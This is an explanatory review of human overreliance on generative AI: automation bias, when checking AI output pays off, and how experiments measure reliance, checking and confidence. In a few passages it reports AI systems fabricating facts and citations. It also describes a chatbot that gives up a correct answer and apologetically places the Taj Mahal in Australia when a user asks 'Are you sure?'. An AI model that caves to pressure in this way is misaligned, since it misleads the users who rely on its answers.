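# Overreliance on generative AI: unchecked output, overconfident users and the measured benefits of assistance

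## What overreliance is and why it matters for measuring AI's benefits

Overreliance on AI means accepting or acting on AI output that is wrong, usually because nobody checked it. Psychologists described the same behaviour in users of cockpit and control-room automation long before chatbots existed. The concern has widened now that people use generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, in ordinary office work, study and research. Overreliance also makes it harder to measure how much AI improves people's work. An assistant that is usually right can improve someone's work, but each mistake the person passes on reduces that improvement.

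In October 2025 West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham in England, wrote a report for the city's safety advisory group, which advises on the safety of sports events. The report covered the risks of a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. It listed Maccabi's most recent match in Britain as one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reported in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that an interviewee from the force traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The interviewee called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a fluent statement that a model has made up. The chief constable had twice told MPs that AI played no part, and then wrote to correct himself. In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026),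 the Home Affairs Committee concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence" on its information.

The false sentence includes an opponent, a competition and a date, and it looks like something a person had looked up. A quick check of either club's past fixtures would have shown that it was false.

The advisory group had settled on barring Maccabi's fans eight days before it received the report, so the invented match did not cause that decision. However, the Home Affairs Committee found that some questionable claims in an earlier police letter also came from an AI search. Cooke blamed the force's one-sided assessment on confirmation bias, which can occur without AI. The police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), is investigating an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has not yet made any findings.

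Cases like this become public because they went wrong. Searches that return correct answers don't prompt inquiries, so no number of scandals can show whether staff with Copilot do better or worse work than staff without it.

### Accepting and rejecting

*Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about fifty papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, sorts the possible outcomes by whether the AI is right and whether the user accepts its output.

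| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance therefore means both accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring correct output that would have helped. It gets less press coverage than overreliance, but it also reduces the benefit of assistance, as when an analyst ignores a correct warning.

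In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish overreliance, a behaviour, from trust, a state of mind. Trust makes reliance more likely, but so does time pressure. Someone facing a deadline may paste in an answer they half doubt.

The table classifies each decision by its outcome, so even a sensible decision can count as overreliance. Passi and colleagues borrow an example from Fok and Weld (2023), in which a person gets a certain kind of decision right 60% of the time and an AI gets it right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, accepting the AI's answer is sensible, but it still counts as overreliance when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld propose judging the decision by whether the person or the AI should have been expected to do better. Most studies nonetheless judge by the outcome, so their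 counts of overreliance can include sensible decisions to accept answers from a tool that is nearly always right.

The table does not show checking, meaning any effort to find out whether an output is correct before using it. A user can end up in a good cell by luck, after accepting a correct answer without checking it, and a user who checks carefully can still miss an error.

### Where the idea comes from

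The vocabulary comes from research on automation in aircraft and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". Misuse, they argued, can lead people to monitor a system badly or make biased decisions. Disuse commonly follows from false alarms. If a fault is rare and the alarm is sensitive enough never to miss it, most alarms will be false, and operators may come to ignore real ones too. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, "abuse", for cases where designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) later connected misuse and disuse with users' attitudes to the machine, particularly trust.

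Automation bias is the older term for favouring a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that illustrates it. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and gauges for 100 events that required a button press. Some had an automated aid that announced each event and displayed the right response. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

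The aid gave no alert for six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid displayed an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Skitka calls the first kind of mistake an omission error and the second a commission error. The West Ham sentence is a commission error. A reader who trusts an AI summary and never learns that it left out the crucial paragraph has made an omission error.

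Too much trust in the aid does not fully explain these results. The students underestimated its accuracy, thinking its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, even though accurate instruments were on the same screen.

Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance", arguing that it can misrepresent why people err with computer support and so encourage remedies, such as training, that leave some of the causes untouched. This seems a good reason to use the word only for accepting wrong output, and to treat the cause as an open question.

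### What generative AI changes

A cockpit alarm concerns one event, and the pilot can check the gauge beside it to see whether the alarm was right. Text from a large language model, the kind of system behind Copilot and other chatbots, is rarely so easy to check. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a passage can be partly correct, and a user can follow its general direction but reject particular claims. Over a long exchange, it also becomes hard to tell the model's ideas from the user's. For career advice or emotional support, there may be no agreed right answer. The four-cell table is therefore only an approximation here, and it works best where someone can mark an answer right or wrong.

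Errors are also hard to spot because language models write false statements in the same confident prose as true ones. Passi and colleagues report that users often take the fluency, length and speed of an answer as signs of its accuracy. A long draft also takes more effort to evaluate than a single autocomplete suggestion, which discourages people from trying. Asking the model to confirm its answer is an unreliable way to check it. Passi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that locates the Taj Mahal correctly but, when the user asks "Are you sure?", apologises and puts it in Australia.

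Errors also vary unpredictably from task to task. The same chatbot may write code, summarise reports and advise on relationships, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this breadth can create an illusion of universal competence. Even clerical work with a definite right answer can go wrong. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that the journal *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. Its authors had used Copilot to turn PubMed IDs, the catalogue numbers of biomedical papers, into formatted references, and submitted the result without checking it. Most of the dozen or so references did not appear in any public database. The authors could have caught the errors by looking up the IDs they already had.

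infoDOCKET's *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (2026) reports an audit of nearly 2.5 million papers, which found that fabricated citations in the biomedical literature had increased twelvefold in two years. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that does not exist. Unchecked AI output probably explains part of the increase, but the count does not distinguish it from deliberate invention. The count also excludes false references that authors caught before publication.

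Ibrahim and colleagues argue that overreliance may not fade as AI improves, because errors become harder to detect as the output grows more convincing. A better model gives its users fewer wrong answers to accept, but perhaps also less chance of noticing each one.

### Measuring the benefit

The standard way to find out whether AI helps is a randomized trial. Researchers might recruit 200 office workers and randomly assign 100 to work with AI (the treatment group) and 100 to work without it (the control group). Everyone does the same tasks, and the researchers score the results. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average scores, and "treatment benefits" are the measured gains from giving people AI.

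People who choose to use AI may be more skilled, keener or busier than those who don't, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would confuse those differences with the effect of the AI. Random assignment in this design makes the groups alike on average, apart from chance differences, which matter less as the groups get larger.

A treatment effect already includes the users' mistakes, provided the scoring detects them. Researchers give people the AI and score the work they hand in, so each wrong answer that users fail to catch lowers the treatment group's average. In a trial that measured time but not accuracy, the people who checked nothing might appear to benefit most.

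Two claims link confidence to these measured gains. The first is that overconfident users check AI output less, and the second is that less checking reduces the benefit of assistance. Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds actual accuracy. Users may be overconfident about their own ability, the AI or the finished work, and each kind may have a different effect.

The second claim can be true even if AI helps on average. Skitka's figures illustrate this, although they come from a much simpler machine. The table gives the average number of correct responses, and the middle row is the difference between the other two.

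| Events | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88 events) | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid silent or wrong (12 events) | 5.64 | 11.83 | −6.19 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

Overall, the students with the aid handled about five more events in a hundred correctly than the students without it. The difference would have been about eleven if they had handled the twelve events on which the aid failed as well as the unaided students did. Their extra errors on those events removed more than half of the potential gain, but a researcher who looked only at the bottom row would see that the aid helped and miss this loss.

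Better checking might not have recovered all six events, because comparing every announcement with the gauges takes attention, and students who did so might have made mistakes elsewhere. The size of the loss also depends on how often the aid failed, which the experimenters chose. Skitka's account of the method omits how students were divided into the two groups, so the numbers are better as an illustration than as an estimate of a treatment effect.

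Either claim could also be true without the other. Overconfident users might check less but lose very little, if the AI is almost always right or if they would not have recognised its errors anyway. Or checking might matter a great deal while confidence has little effect on who does it, since a tight deadline can keep any user from checking, however confident they are.

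## Why a confident user might check less, and what that would cost

An office worker who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract might overrate their own ability to read contracts, the chatbot's accuracy, or the quality of the summary they are about to send. Only some of these mistakes would make the worker check it less.

### What users can be overconfident about

People who overrate their own unaided ability tend to ignore good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) found that participants who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on an AI system. Participants in *To Err Is AI!* (2024) also relied too little on the AI, possibly in part because they underestimated it, although they were optimistic about how well they and the AI would do together.

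Confidence in one's own ability may even encourage checking. Koch's (2026) review of research on AI and self-assessment, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, cites a survey in which workers who were more confident in their own abilities evaluated AI output more actively. The survey measured confidence, which may have been justified, so it provides little evidence about overconfidence.

People who overrate the AI's accuracy are more likely to accept bad advice. Research led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are (UC Irvine, 2025). Steyvers calls the difference between what the models know and what people think they know the calibration gap. He also describes a discrimination gap, which concerns how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A user could know that a chatbot is right 90% of the time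 and still not know which answers to doubt. People can also rely too much on a machine without overrating it. Skitka's students underestimated their aid's accuracy and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

People who overrate the finished work, or their own ability to spot errors, are likely to stop checking too early. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people AI help with logic problems from a law school admission test, and the participants overestimated how well they had done. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* warns that stopping at one prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than users realise. Koch explains that people judge themselves by the output. Novices can usually see their inexperience in essays they write themselves, but AI lets them produce a polished essay without understanding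 the subject any better.

A survey that asks people only how confident they feel would not distinguish between these beliefs, so a high score could go with either more checking or less.

### When checking pays

A simple rule shows how a mistaken belief can change a decision to check. It needs four quantities:

- *r* is the chance that the AI's output is right.
- *d* is the chance that a check catches an error, if there is one.
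- *L* is the loss from an error that gets through, minus whatever it costs to fix an error that the check catches.
- *c* is the cost of the check.

An error is present with probability 1 − *r*, and the check catches it with probability *d*, so on average the check saves (1 − *r*)*dL*. Checking pays when

(1 − *r*)*dL* > *c*.

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, a check takes 3 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and catching an error saves 60 minutes. The check saves 0.10 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. A user who believes the AI is right 98% of the time would expect the same check to save 0.02 × 0.8 × 60 = 0.96 minutes, and would skip it.

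Suppose the AI saves 20 minutes per task, not counting time lost to checks and errors. A user who checks spends 3 minutes checking and loses an average of 1.2 minutes to errors the check misses, for a net gain of 15.8 minutes. A user who never checks loses an average of 6 minutes to errors, for a net gain of 14 minutes. Overconfidence about the AI therefore reduces the benefit by only about a ninth.

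The result depends heavily on how much time an error wastes. The table varies only that time and shows the average net gain per task in minutes.

| Cost of an error | Gain with a check | Gain without a check | Choice of a user who believes the AI is 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 16.4 | 17.0 | Skips the check and loses nothing |
| 60 minutes | 15.8 | 14.0 | Skips the check and loses 1.8 |
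| 180 minutes | 13.4 | 2.0 | Skips the check and loses 11.4 |
| 240 minutes | 12.2 | −4.0 | Checks and loses nothing |

Overrating the AI does no harm when an error wastes so little time that nobody should check, or so much that even this user checks. Between those extremes it does harm, and near the upper end it removes most of the AI's benefit. A user who put the AI's accuracy at 99% would skip the check even when an error wasted 240 minutes, and would do better without the AI.

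In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of chatbot users, participants said that whether they checked an answer depended partly on what was at stake. One participant checked information again when "it really has to be correct", as for a university essay.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) develop a fuller model of the same decision. Their worker can do the task alone, hand it to the AI without checking, or hand it over and choose how much effort to put into checking. More effort catches more errors, but each extra bit catches fewer than the last and is more burdensome. As in the simple rule, the value of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate.

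In one of the paper's simulations, the AI is right 65% of the time and workers believe it is right 70% of the time. This small overestimate widens the range of workers whose output gets worse when they have access to AI. An underestimate of the same size leads more workers to work alone, which reduces both the harm and the benefit. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, and the paper does not test whether real workers behave this way.

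In the model, confidence in one's own ability can also have the opposite effect. A worker who catches an error has to redo the task, so catching it is worth more to someone who expects to get the task right. Workers who overrate their own skill should therefore hand fewer tasks to the AI and check its output more carefully when they do.

Users who overrate their ability to spot errors may see more value in a first check, because they think it is more likely to find something, but less value in a second. Suppose a user skims an answer and finds nothing wrong. The user thinks skimming catches 80% of errors, but it catches only 30%. The chance that an error remains is about 7%, while the user puts it at about 2%. A proper check that would catch 80% of the remaining errors is worth about 3.5 minutes, more than the three minutes it takes. The user values it at only about one minute, and so skips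 it.

Actual detection rates may be far below 80%. Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with the records of one clinician who diagnosed 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. The clinician matched the experts' labels on 44.7% of cases alone and on 39.5% with AI, while taking about a third less time with AI. The AI alone matched them on 36.8%. Under their model, these figures imply that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. This is only an illustration from one clinician, but at that rate the check in the worked example would save only about half a minute, and skipping it would be sensible.

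### From single checks to the measured benefit

The checking rule concerns one user's time. Many trials measure accuracy instead, and a second formula connects overreliance to the difference that they report. Let *h* be people's accuracy without AI, *a*₁ their accuracy with AI when its output is right, and *a*₀ their accuracy with AI when its output is wrong. The benefit of assistance is

*B* = *r*(*a*₁ − *h*) − (1 − *r*)(*h* − *a*₀).

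The first part is the gain on items that the AI gets right. The second part, (1 − *r*)(*h* − *a*₀), is the loss from overreliance, which is how often the AI is wrong multiplied by how much worse people then do than they would have alone.

Setting *B* to zero gives the break-even point, the AI accuracy at which assistance neither helps nor harms:

*r** = (*h* − *a*₀) / (*a*₁ − *a*₀).

Suppose people get 60% of questions right alone and the AI gets 90% right. For simplicity, suppose also that they accept every correct AI answer. If they never check, they also accept every wrong one. If their checks catch 80% of the wrong answers, and they then solve those questions with their usual 60% accuracy, they correct 48% of the AI's errors.

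| | No checking | Checks catch 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI is right | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong | 0% | 48% |
| Gain on items the AI gets right | +36 points | +36 points |
| Loss from overreliance | −6 points | −1.2 points |
| **Benefit of assistance** | **+30 points** | **+34.8 points** |
| Break-even AI accuracy | 60% | 23% |

A trial of the people who never check would report a gain of 30 percentage points, almost five fewer than they could have had.

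The bottom row shows what checking adds when the AI is weaker. People who accept every answer benefit only if the AI is more accurate than they are, but people who check can benefit from a less accurate AI because they keep its good answers and replace many of its bad ones. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), in which Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by expected performance, gives an extreme example. An AI classifies images correctly only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people see at once whether it is right. People who are 50% accurate alone would reach 55% by accepting the correct answers and answering the rest themselves. Neither calculation counts the time that checking takes, which could make such an AI useless in practice.

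The formula uses one figure for unaided accuracy, although people may do better on some items than others. In Skitka's simulated flights, students without the aid responded correctly to about 82% of the events that the aid handled well and about 99% of those on which it failed, for an overall rate of 84%. Using 84% throughout gives a loss from overreliance of 4.4 events in a hundred, but using the separate rates gives 6.2. The total benefit is about five events in a hundred either way, because the single figure understates the gain and the loss by the same amount.

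Counting how often people accept a chatbot's wrong answers could overstate the damage. If the chatbot fails mainly on questions that most people would also get wrong, its users lose little by following it. To estimate the loss properly, researchers need to know how people without AI do on the questions the AI gets wrong.

### Why people skip checks

One explanation is that fluent answers feel reliable. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant, fluent answers reduce the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to monitor their own thinking, especially when they are novices. Someone who struggles with a contract clause knows they might have misread it, but reading a clear summary of the clause gives them no such warning. In the checking rule, fluency raises the user's estimate of *r* without any evidence that the answer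 is right.

Explanations can also lead users to check less. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a cited source makes an answer easier to verify, whereas an explanation may make the answer feel complete without making it any easier to evaluate. Readers can check an answer against the relevant clause if they are given a link to it, while another paragraph of reasoning adds to the text they have to assess.

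Another explanation is that checking takes effort, and people decide whether the effort is worthwhile. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a strategic choice, although people may make it subconsciously. They tested this in five experiments with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They varied the difficulty of the maze and of the AI's explanation, as well as the payment for a correct answer.

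Explanations made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes, but reduced it in harder ones because following an explanation took much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance further, and so did higher pay. These results fit the checking rule, since people checked more when *c* fell or *L* rose. However, a maze answer is unusually easy to check, because a person can see whether a path reaches the exit. Fok and Weld point out that most explanations in research on AI advice show which features influenced the AI, and don't let a user confirm the answer.

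Shaw and Nave (2026) offer a more ambitious theory in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They extend dual-process theories in psychology, which distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2). A feeling of conflict or uncertainty about an intuitive answer usually prompts deliberation. Shaw and Nave add AI as System 3, a source of reasoning outside the brain that can assist or replace the other two.

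Shaw and Nave distinguish two ways of using AI. In cognitive offloading, a person delegates part of a task but keeps reasoning about it, as when someone does a sum on a calculator and considers whether the result makes sense. In cognitive surrender, the person adopts the AI's answer with little thought and no verification, and may come to regard the reasoning as their own. Shaw and Nave argue that fluent, confident output makes people less likely to scrutinize it and weakens the doubt that would otherwise lead them to deliberate. They consider surrender broader than automation bias because the person stops deliberating altogether.

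If Shaw and Nave are right, users who surrender never weigh the effort of checking against its value. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that people do weigh the two to some extent, so the theories differ on how much it should help to improve incentives. With both payment and feedback, people in Shaw and Nave's experiments followed wrong answers less often, but some still did. Either theory could explain this, since those people may not have stopped to think, or may have decided that the payment was too small to justify the work.

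Surrender is also hard to observe directly. Shaw and Nave count it when a participant consults the AI and follows a wrong answer, so someone who considered the AI's explanation carefully and found it convincing would count too. Their results are good evidence that people adopt wrong answers, but weaker evidence about how much they thought first.

### Whether deferring is a mistake

Following a system that is usually right can be sensible, even if it is sometimes wrong. Fok and Weld describe two loan applications with identical details, for which an AI makes the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults. If researchers judge reliance by the outcome, a loan officer who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, although the officer had no way to tell the cases apart.

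Shaw and Nave accept much of this. They write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when a system is statistically superior. In an article on their research, Wharton Executive Education (2026) also says that deferring may be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people.

The argument for deferring to the AI is strongest when users can only choose between its answer and their own, but often they can also check its answer. In the worked example, accepting the AI's output unchecked saves 14 minutes compared with doing the task alone, so deferring looks rational. Checking the output saves 15.8 minutes, so a comparison between only the AI and the unaided person would miss the 1.8 minutes lost by not checking.

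To defer sensibly, a user also needs a reasonable estimate of the AI's accuracy on the task at hand. A chatbot's good record on summaries may be a poor guide to the accuracy of its references. And someone who always defers can never do better than the AI, because they never use their own knowledge to correct it.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. The framework measures how often a person goes with the AI in cases where the two initially disagree. It then compares the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Part of the shortfall comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The rest, called discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

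Suppose two people each disagree with an AI ten times, and the AI is right in nine of those cases. Both follow it nine times. One rejects the single wrong answer and gets everything right. The other rejects a correct answer and accepts the wrong one, making two mistakes. They rely on the AI equally often, but the second person needs a better way to tell which answer is wrong, which advice to trust the AI less would not provide.

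A rational user may also check less than other people would like. Suppose the user loses only 20 of the 60 minutes that an error wastes, and colleagues lose the rest. The three-minute check would then save the user only 1.6 minutes on average, so even a user with an accurate view of the AI would skip it. Huang and colleagues model this conflict with an employer who loses more from a failed task than the worker does. In their model, some workers produce worse work when they use AI, although none is overconfident. Unchecked work is therefore poor evidence of overconfidence unless researchers also measure what the user believed.

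### Why better AI may lead to less checking

As AI improves, each check is less likely to find an error. With the numbers in the worked example, checking stops being worthwhile once the AI is right more than 93.75% of the time. An improvement that takes the AI past this threshold can increase the number of errors in the finished work, because users may stop checking.

Suppose a user checks the AI's work when it is 93% accurate but stops checking when accuracy rises to 94%. The checks caught 80% of the errors, so the share of finished tasks containing an error rises from 1.4% to 6%. The user's net gain still rises slightly, from about 16.2 to 16.4 minutes per task, because the time saved on checks outweighs the extra errors. But anyone else who depends on the work receives more than four times as many mistakes.

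In simulations by Huang and colleagues, some workers do a task efficiently themselves but are bad at catching an AI's errors. When the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, some of these workers stop doing the task and hand it over unchecked. Their own accuracy was 75%, so the quality of their output falls even though the AI has improved.

If the AI in the worked example improved further, to 99% accuracy, only 1% of unchecked tasks would contain an error, fewer than remained when the user checked the 93% version. The user who once overrated the AI at 98% would no longer lose anything by skipping the check. But people may also give a better AI more important work, which raises *L* and can make checking worthwhile again. If the remaining errors are harder to spot, as Ibrahim and colleagues expect, *d* also falls and checks catch fewer of them.

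Users who stop checking also lose their main evidence of how accurate the AI is. They see its fluent answers but discover few of its mistakes, unless a colleague or customer finds one. They could then keep believing for months that it is right 98% of the time, even if it were right only 90% of the time on their tasks.

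## How experiments measure reliance, checking and confidence

In experiments, researchers choose questions with known answers and often write the AI's mistakes themselves, so they can count how often people accept wrong answers. But each of the usual measures is also affected by things other than overreliance.

### Follow and override rates

The most direct way to measure reliance is to plant errors in the AI's answers, as Shaw and Nave did with reasoning problems. The follow rate is the share of consulted AI answers that people adopt, and the override rate is the share they reject. Suppose 50 people each consult an AI on ten questions, and researchers make four of its answers wrong. Together they see 200 wrong answers and 300 right ones. If they adopt 120 of the wrong answers and 270 of the right ones, their follow rate is 60% on wrong answers and 90% on right ones.

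Researchers need to measure both how often people override the AI's planted errors and how often they accept its good answers. Someone who distrusts everything the AI produces would override every planted error but would also reject every good answer.

Planted errors are often much more common than real ones, because a study with few errors would need far more participants. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave people right and wrong advice equally often on logic questions from a law school admission test. Accuracy rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. They warn against treating this gain as the realistic benefit of a chatbot, since they set the error rate themselves.

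The AI's error rate can greatly change the measured benefit. Suppose the 50 people above would get 60% of the questions right alone, and that they always find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one but always get the question wrong after rejecting a right one. They are then 90% accurate when the AI is right and 40% accurate when it is wrong. If the AI gets four in ten questions wrong, it improves their accuracy by 10 percentage points. If it gets one in twenty wrong, the same behaviour improves their accuracy by 27.5 points.

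That calculation assumes that people treat the AI the same way at both error rates, which is doubtful. Participants who keep noticing mistakes may become suspicious, so an experiment in which the AI is often wrong could understate how readily people accept its mistakes when they are rare.

### Switching from a first answer

Some studies measure the agreement fraction, which is how often people's final answers match the AI's. It can be high even if the AI had no influence. Suppose someone's final answers match the AI's on eight questions out of ten, but they had chosen the same answer on six of those before seeing the AI's. The agreement fraction is 80%. They switched to the AI's answer on two of the four questions where they first disagreed with it, so the switch fraction is 50%. To measure overreliance, researchers also have to separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, because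 people should agree with the AI when it is correct.

Researchers measure switching by asking people to answer alone, showing them the AI's answer and letting them answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. The design lets researchers sort disagreements into four kinds. The counts below are invented.

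| First answer | AI's answer | Person's decision | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on the AI | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps first answer | Underreliance | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps first answer | Correct self-reliance | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance | 1 |

Relative AI reliance is the share of helpful corrections that people accept, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is the share of harmful corrections that they reject, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. These people rarely accept bad advice, but they also reject much of the good advice.

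The table leaves out all cases in which the person's first answer matches the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance from those cases. Yet if the person and the AI make the same mistake, the AI may have stopped the person from reconsidering. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use a broader definition of overreliance, which includes keeping a wrong answer that the AI shares. Another ten use a narrower definition that does not count these cases, so two studies could observe identical behaviour and report different amounts of overreliance.

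Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice may also change how they use that advice. Bo and colleagues chose this design because paid online participants have little stake in the task, so showing them the advice immediately could produce artificially high overreliance. But many office workers open a chatbot before they have thought about the problem, and the two-step design may underestimate their overreliance.

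### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far a person moves toward the AI's figure:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 300 beans, the AI suggests 500, and the person settles on 450. The weight of advice is 150/200, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its figure.

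Giving advice a high weight is a problem only if the advice is bad. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked Japanese students to estimate how much of a news article a person had written. Students gave ChatGPT's advice an average weight of 0.592 and other students' advice 0.326. The advice was about equally accurate on average, at 72.1% from ChatGPT and 71.9% from other students. Relying much more on ChatGPT therefore made little difference to the accuracy of students' final estimates, which was 73.4% with ChatGPT's advice and 72.7% with other students' advice.

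Averages can also mislead, because an average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway or that half the people copied the AI and the rest ignored it. Bo and colleagues found mostly the second pattern when participants estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. They would classify 79.7% of the estimates as reliance if any real movement toward the advice counted, 60.7% if people had to move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they had to adopt nearly the whole suggestion.

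The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because it then divides by zero. Fu and Hanaki dropped 116 of their 2,610 observations for this reason. When the first estimate is close to the advice, the formula can produce extreme weights, which Bo and colleagues excluded. One of their participants guessed 600, saw advice of 544 and changed the estimate to 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3.

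### Textual similarity

An essay or a report has no single answer that a user could switch to, so some researchers measure reliance by comparing the submitted text with the AI's. One simple measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. "The policeman kept his old promise" and "The policeman broke his old promise" share five of seven distinct words, so their similarity is 0.71, even though the second sentence contradicts the first.

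Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, used this measure and three others, which compared structure, meaning and sentiment. Their 47 participants did two writing tasks about a short story, one of them with an AI suggestion. Texts about the same story are naturally similar, so the researchers measured a baseline by comparing the unaided texts with suggestions that their writers had never seen. Similarity of meaning was 0.642 without AI and 0.676 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

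Word overlap rose from 0.093 to 0.108 with AI, which suggests some copying. But the researchers had vetted every suggestion for accuracy, so copying one was not overreliance. Welzel and Vincent call it adoption. High similarity may simply mean that the AI wrote something good and the user sensibly kept it.

Low similarity between the AI suggestion and the submitted text does not rule out reliance either. Of the 37 participants who said they had used the suggestion, 22 mentioned that it gave them direction and only 10 mentioned wording. A user could rewrite every sentence of an AI draft and still keep a false claim from it. Counting the planted false claims that remain in the submitted text would come closer to measuring overreliance.

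### Measures of checking

A person who overrides a wrong answer may have checked it, already known it was wrong, or guessed. To find out which, researchers have to observe whether the person checks the answer.

Experiments can record which sources people open. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), hover and click rates for references were below 25% on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. A click shows only that someone opened the page, and an expert may spot an error without opening anything. The experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) therefore logged both the links people followed and the searches they ran themselves, and also asked them which sources they had used.

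Time is easier to record but harder to interpret. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), the experimenters timed how long people spent reading a response and then evaluating it. They locked the evaluation questions for the first 20 seconds, so even an uninterested participant has a reading time of at least 20 seconds. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) treats response time as a sign of mental effort, but notes that a long time may mean an explanation was hard to follow. In one of Bo and colleagues' conditions, the AI gave its reasoning without the final answer. People took longer, but some of that time must have gone into working out what the AI was recommending.

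Follow-up questions are another sign of checking. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies in nearly half a million exchanges with chatbots. "What is your source?" and "Are you sure?" both count as checking, even if the user simply believes the chatbot's answer. The records don't include clicks on sources or searches outside the chat, so a user who looks up the answer elsewhere, confirms it and moves on would count as having accepted it without a visible check.

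Self-reports can cover checks that leave no record. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 38% of participants said they always verified the answers they received and 51% said they did so selectively. "Verified" could mean anything from rereading the answer to finding an independent source, and people may overstate how careful they are.

Some studies measure whether people can find an error when they look for one. In the experiment on explanation interfaces, participants who called a solution wrong also had to identify the faulty step, which made it harder to succeed by guessing. This estimates *d*, the chance that a check catches an error, but not how often the same people would check without being told to.

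Experiments measure checking less often than reliance. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers often introduce ways to make users engage with advice but barely measure how they engage. One reason is that much checking happens in people's heads or on another device, where it is hard to observe. Experimenters also tend to prevent checking. Bo and colleagues chose questions that a search engine could not easily solve, and Fu and Hanaki banned phones and disabled the internet connection. These precautions stop cheating, but participants can then check an answer only by thinking about it again, whereas an office worker who doubts a reference can look it up.

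### Measures of confidence

The wording and timing of a question determine which kind of confidence it measures. Bo and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5 before and after the advice, so the first rating measures confidence in their unaided answers and the second measures confidence in the finished work. *Is That Clear?* asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were in using the AI's response unchanged, which measures confidence in the AI's output. Because the paper also treats willingness to use a response unchanged as reliance, the same rating can't be used to test whether confidence leads to reliance.

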